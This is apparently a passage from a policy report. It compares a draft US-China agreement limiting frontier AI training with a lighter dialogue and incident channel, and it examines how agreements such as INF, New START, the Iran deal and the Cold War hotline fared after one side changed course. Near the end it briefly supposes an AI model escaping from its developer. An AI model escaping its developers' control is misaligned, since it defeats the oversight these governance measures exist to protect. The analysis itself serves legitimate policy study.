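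*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, proposed using national laws and a treaty to hold off superintelligence for twenty years. A red-team critique, written to find weaknesses in the plan, argues that it misreads Chinese politics. The draft agreement is open to a similar objection. It gives China equal power on the council, which should appeal to Beijing. But it relies on the Chinese state keeping a bargain once it understands the danger, and offers little to deal with a leadership that sees foreign inspectors as a threat to its own rule.

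The remaining premise is that each government can bind its own companies. China's leaders can give orders to Chinese developers without going through a court, but they can also cancel those orders without telling anyone. American promises take longer to make and are harder to break in secret. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Constitution would require the government to pay for any chips it took over. A ban on research could violate the right to free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to ban a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban is lawful.

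The dialogue avoids these problems by placing no requirements on companies. This is also a weakness, because most AI incidents happen inside companies, and the US government cannot warn China about an accident that an American developer has not disclosed.

### A breakdown one year after signature

Suppose the United States and China sign the draft and carry it out. A year later, during a crisis over Taiwan, China expels the American inspectors, and the United States expels the Chinese ones the same day. The draft requires a country that wants to leave to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that leaves because it feels threatened is unlikely to give these up first, so this scenario assumes that neither does.

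Each side would have given up a year of frontier training, but their other losses differ. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement gives up America's technological lead. American developers would start again with better models than their Chinese rivals, but Chinese developers could have spent the year learning from those models. The limits on research into chip manufacturing would have held back China's chip industry, which is trying to catch up, and Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest how much Chinese chip output could matter by 2030. China would also have told the United States where its large data centres are.

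How fast each side could resume depends mostly on its chips. The middle column of the table gives estimates by Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their theoretical top speed. The last column multiplies those estimates by a thousand to cover a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is closer to the frontier.

| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Time to reach the banned level (10²⁴ FLOP) | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
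|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |

A country with a large data centre could break the limit the day the inspectors left if its equipment were ready. But it might first have to replace slow cables and bring back engineers who had moved to other work, which could take weeks or months. Neither side could quickly make up the year of lost research unless it had cheated.

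The United States would restart faster than China. Kahl estimates that American firms have about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones. If an American developer used 700,000 H100-equivalents for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would need about 17 days, while a Chinese developer with 100,000 would need about 117. China would therefore have more to fear from an American exit than the United States would from a Chinese one. That gives China a reason to stay in the agreement, but also a reason to hide some chips in case the United States leaves.

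Each side would know at once that the other had expelled its inspectors. It would also have a list, at most 90 days old, of the other's data centres and the number and type of chips in each. Satellites could show which sites were using a lot of power, but not what those sites were training. A government could therefore have months to respond to a new frontier model but only hours to respond to a smaller banned one. It might be tempted to bomb the sites on the list while it still could.

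If the dialogue broke down after a year instead, neither side would have much to rebuild. Each would have given up a few diplomats' time and whatever it had disclosed about its accidents. The main loss would be the other side's warnings. Silence from the other side would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had gone wrong, that it was angry, or that its officials had not yet heard about an accident.

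A pacing law like Amodei's would fall between these two cases. American developers would have lost two or three months on each new generation of models, but they could return to full speed as soon as Congress repealed the law. China would learn about the delay from public reporting.

### Who holds the chips

Gathering chips into a few large sites can make a breakout slower or faster. It slows a government that cheats in secret. Once inspectors have accounted for every large cluster, that government may have only a hundred hidden chips, which would need four months to reach a level that 100,000 chips reach in three hours.

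But consolidation helps a government that openly withdraws from the agreement and keeps the chips on its own territory to start a large training run sooner. A hundred scattered clusters of 1,000 chips each are awkward to combine for one run. If the agreement has already moved them into a single building, the government only has to connect them properly, although the building is also an easier target for its rival.

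Breakout would be slowest if the chips were out of both governments' reach. Scher and colleagues mention moving important sites to third countries, which could seize or destroy the equipment if its owner left the agreement. The owner would then have to build new data centres and find chips for them. If the members had scrapped the existing chips and factories, starting again might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

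A host country would gain great power over both rivals, but it would also have to resist pressure from each. Few countries are strong enough to do that and trusted enough by both sides. The US government now treats Singapore as a place where chips are diverted, so it is a less natural choice than it might once have seemed.

The other option is a remote off switch. The United States and China could each install one in the other's data centres, so that neither could keep its chips running after leaving the agreement. This would make a breakout take longer without requiring anyone to move equipment. But in a crisis, each government would worry that the other was about to use its switch, and might use its own first.

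The draft would also require members to refuse chips to any country that leaves, but because of where the factories are, this rule would be likely to hurt China and not the United States. If China left, Taiwan and the Netherlands would probably comply, since they already restrict sales to China. If the United States left, they would have to cut off American companies, and few people in Taipei would risk losing American protection to do that.

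### The two designs compared

| Question | Draft agreement | Dialogue and incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Whose cooperation does it need? | The United States and China every day; chipmakers, data-centre owners and researchers; Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan | A few officials on each side; developers who report their accidents |
| Who can stop it alone, and how fast? | Either rival, within a day in practice, although the text requires a year's notice | Either government, by not answering |
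| What remains when a sponsor leaves? | National laws, a list of data centres, trained inspectors, and old models that still work | Contacts and any agreed definition of an incident |
| Can it serve the opposite purpose? | Yes: the list can help an attacker, and the trade rules can isolate a rival | Partly: either side can send false warnings or use reports to find weaknesses |

After a breakdown, the draft agreement could no longer serve its main purpose, but part of it might survive in a changed form. If China left the two-member council, the United States could make every decision alone, and the agreement would work much like a stricter set of export controls with better records. This would be useful to Washington, but it is hardly what China would have agreed to, and Chinese negotiators would presumably see the danger in advance. The incident channel would work only if both governments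 kept answering it, which would take little effort and no new agreement.

An alliance split would barely affect the dialogue, because no ally takes part in it. The draft agreement could lose access to the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese firms it depends on to control chip production. European governments would also have to choose between obeying a council on which they had no seat and staying outside without new chips.

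If relations between Washington and Beijing improve further, the dialogue can take on more without changing its form. Officials could define an incident, then practise sending a warning. They could also start notifying each other of large training runs, a step in the second stage of the draft's path. None of the draft's limits could take effect through the dialogue, because they would need a negotiation that neither government has proposed.

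## Arms-control agreements after one side changed course

No agreement to limit frontier AI exists, so no government has withdrawn from one. Governments have withdrawn from agreements on missiles and uranium, and different parts of those agreements often stopped working years apart. Two of the least demanding Cold War agreements continued almost without interruption.

### Missiles that stayed destroyed

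The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The text in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* gave each side three years to destroy these missiles and their launchers. Each side could first remove and keep the nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination, according to an official history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

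The treaty also allowed short-notice inspections for 13 years. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side's yearly quota fell from 20 to 15 and then to 10, which adds up to 185 inspections. American inspectors also permanently monitored a factory in Votkinsk that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two looked alike, so the inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20 left the factory inside a slightly larger SS-25, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains.

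The Soviet Union was one of the two parties to the INF Treaty. It dissolved in 1991, early in the inspection period, but the inspections continued. Six of the new states had sites open to inspection, and Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took an active part, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, but the treaty's missile ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and American inspectors no longer had the right to check. The treaty's commission could discuss the accusation but had no power to settle it.

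The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The notice period restrained neither the United States nor Russia, because both suspended their obligations on the first day. The Pentagon started making parts for new missiles in March and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended. It could move that fast because the treaty had never banned similar missiles on ships, so engineers only had to adapt a naval missile to launch from land.

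Still, none of the 2,692 destroyed missiles were rebuilt. The US Army did not send a new ground-launched system of this range abroad until 2024, when it sent one to the Philippines. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) reports that Russia has used its new Oreshnik missile, with conventional warheads, against Ukraine and has deployed it to Belarus. The inspectors' skills also lasted. Later treaties on long-range missiles and chemical weapons relied on inspections too, and Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* records that the American inspection agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994.

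### New START came apart in stages

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. A cap of 800 launchers, including those not in use, made it harder for either country to expand suddenly. The two countries checked compliance with up to 18 inspections a year, regular data exchanges, and notices when weapons moved.

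| Part of the arrangement | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed |
| Data and notices under the treaty | Russia stopped sending them in 2023, and the United States followed |
| Legal limits | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Limits in practice | Russia says it will keep to them while the United States does; Washington has made no promise |
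| Notices of ballistic missile launches | Russia said in 2023 that it would continue them under a separate 1988 agreement |

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. According to The Republic, he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, but the Kremlin promised to respect the treaty's caps. The treaty allowed withdrawal with three months' notice but did not provide for suspension. Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that a senior Russian diplomat announced in March that Moscow had stopped all notices, including those of missile tests. The next day, Russia said that a separate 1988 agreement on launches still applied.

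The caps then held for three years without inspections or data exchanges. American officials concluded that Russia had not gone far over the limits, though it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. They based this on satellites and other intelligence. Russia may have complied because it had a war to pay for, or because the United States could have answered a build-up with its many spare warheads.

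The United States and Russia had already used New START's only extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On the day the treaty expired, the two militaries agreed to restore a high-level dialogue they had suspended in 2021 (The Washington Times, 2026). Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. His ministry's legal position is that neither country is "bound by any obligations" (TASS, 2026).

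*Life after New START*, a post in a newsletter on Russian nuclear forces, described an option in which Washington would neither add warheads nor promise restraint. The United States has done roughly this in public. Congress has provided $62 million for work on reopening the four launch tubes that the Navy closed on each submarine to comply with New START. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command still counted 20 tubes per submarine, which excludes those four, according to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check how many warheads either country has, because the official figures stopped with the treaty.

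On 20 October Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters that he saw no basis for resuming arms-control talks, according to RIA Novosti. A month later Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022. No negotiations have begun, and China still refuses to discuss cuts while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the other two.

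### The Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. For 15 years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA got more access than ordinary safeguards provide, and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

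Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The deal was a political commitment with no withdrawal clause, so an announcement was enough to leave it. The United States reimposed sanctions in two stages, in August and November.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year while it waited for the Europeans to make up for the lost trade. In January 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up a company called Instex to allow trade with Iran without moving money across its border. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter to Iran, and an Iranian importer would likewise pay an Iranian exporter. Instex completed one transaction, for medical goods, in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. The method was workable, but most large companies would rather lose access to the Iranian market than to the American one.

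Iran began breaking the 2015 nuclear deal's limits in July 2019, one at a time and usually about two months apart. It exceeded the stockpile limit first and the enrichment limit a week later, then began enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges and at its underground plant at Fordow. It announced each step in advance and said it would reverse them all if sanctions relief returned. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

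Iran allowed the extra inspections until February 2021, 19 months after it first broke the deal's limits. Under New START, inspections ended before the caps did. The difference is probably that Iran was using its breaches to put pressure on the Europeans and needed inspectors to confirm them. Ordinary safeguards inspections continued until the war of June 2025.

### Turning the veto around

The deal's negotiators had planned for Iranian cheating. UN sanctions normally need a Security Council vote, which Russia or China could veto. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, reversed the question that the Council would vote on:

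1. A participant in the deal tells the Council that another is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the old sanctions off.
3. If it passes no such resolution, the sanctions return.

Under this mechanism, which diplomats called *snapback*, a veto in the second step would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore them alone, and Russia and China could not block this under the rules.

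The United States tried to use the snapback clause of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in August 2020, but most of the UN Security Council replied that it was no longer a participant in the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. A resolution to keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China declared the move void. The clause prevented Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions' return, but it could not make either country enforce them.

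The Europeans probably hurried because the power would expire in October if they did not use it. It was also their biggest threat, and after carrying it out they had much less to offer or withhold.

### Two agreements that lasted

The hotline between Washington and Moscow came out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive. The two governments signed a short memorandum in June 1963, and the link opened that August. It was a pair of teleprinters joined by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The governments chose text because written messages were harder to misunderstand than a telephone call through interpreters. Operators tested the link every hour, often with passages from literature. Leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and the two governments replaced the equipment several times.

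The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other around the world, and their captains sometimes cut across each other's bows or pointed guns. The agreement forbids simulated attacks on passing ships, provides signals to explain manoeuvres, and requires notice of exercises that could endanger others. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and officers from both navies agreed to meet once a year to review them. The agreement doesn't limit how many ships either side can have or where they can sail.

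Both agreements lasted through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the nuclear tension of the early 1980s. In February 1988, despite the naval agreement, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters Moscow claimed, but neither government left the agreement over it. The agreement renews automatically every three years, and a government that wants to leave must give six months' notice. New START, by contrast, would end unless both governments acted to extend it.

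### Calls that Beijing did not answer

US-Chinese channels have a much worse record. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone line in 2008. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the line had rung for hours in an empty room when Washington used it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart the same day.

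The United States and China began regular talks on safety at sea in 1998, partly inspired by the US-Soviet example. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Military contacts resumed after Biden met Xi in November 2023.

Some of this may be caution, since few Chinese officers would want to speak to the Pentagon before the party leadership had decided what to say. But Chinese officials have also long suspected that better crisis communication would mainly make American patrols safer, and so encourage more of them. American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast far more often than Chinese ones operate near America's. The Soviet navy, by contrast, sailed close to American ships across the world's oceans, so both navies had sailors to protect.

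A line that Beijing cuts to show displeasure is least likely to work when it is most needed, which is a serious objection to treating the Soviet hotline as a model for the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026. Adding a way to send written messages that need no immediate answer would help, because a warning about an escaped AI model could then arrive even if nobody in Beijing was allowed to pick up the telephone.

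### What AI agreements can borrow

Destroying equipment had the most durable effect of anything in these agreements, and it works for chips as it worked for missiles, but it works badly for AI models. An SS-20 was about 16 metres long and came from a factory that inspectors could watch, whereas a copy of a model can fit on a pocket-sized drive, and no inspector could establish that a government had deleted the last one. Destroying hardware has limits too. Iran's atomic energy chief later said that the country had secretly bought spares for the reactor parts it filled with concrete. The Pentagon's quick test in 2019 also suggests that if an agreement scraps AI training clusters but leaves similar chips in use for ordinary cloud services, their owner could convert them to training.

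New START's caps outlasted its inspections partly because missile silos and submarines in port are visible to satellites. An AI agreement could likewise limit things that are visible from outside, such as the number and power supply of large data centres, separately from its rules on what the chips inside may do. If inspectors had to leave, each government could still check compliance with the limits, but not with the rules. The launch notices are a reason to put incident warnings in a separate agreement. If negotiators attach them to a deal on chip sales, a dispute over chips could end both.

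A long notice period helps only if the obligations continue until it ends, and under both the INF Treaty and New START, governments could get round the notice period by suspending their obligations. With nuclear weapons, a government needs time to take full advantage of a suspension. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but would need many months to add warheads to its submarines and probably several years to refill empty silos. With AI, a large data centre could pass the draft agreement's training limit in hours. A notice clause in an AI agreement would therefore have to keep inspectors in place, or keep the chips where the departing government could not use them, until the notice period ended.

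The naval agreement's automatic renewal would be easy to copy for an AI dialogue. It would suit chip controls less well, because a control that renews itself can outlive its purpose, as the satellite rules did. Snapback is also worth copying where one member could block action against itself. For example, the two-member council in Scher and colleagues' draft could let a challenge inspection go ahead unless both members voted to cancel it. The host could still refuse to admit inspectors, but that would be an open breach of the agreement rather than a lawful veto.

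Snapback would not help if a sponsor left the agreement, as the United States did with the Iran deal. If Washington promised China chips in return for inspections and later stopped supplying them, European governments could not replace Nvidia, just as Instex, their channel for trade with Iran, could not replace American banks. China could best protect itself by accepting limits in stages, each only after it had received the matching chips. The United States would then risk China keeping the chips and stopping the inspections.

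The hardest task is giving each side a reason to keep cooperating when it no longer trusts the other. A captain who follows the naval rules protects his own crew even if he distrusts the other navy, and both sides know when two ships have collided. But an AI company may be the only one that knows its model has escaped, so its government can stay silent without being caught. China may also see the warning channel the way it saw the military hotlines, as something that makes it safer for the leading country to keep going. Beijing is more likely to answer if the first warnings concern dangers that Chinese companies also face, such as criminals using a freely available model to attack banks in both countries.
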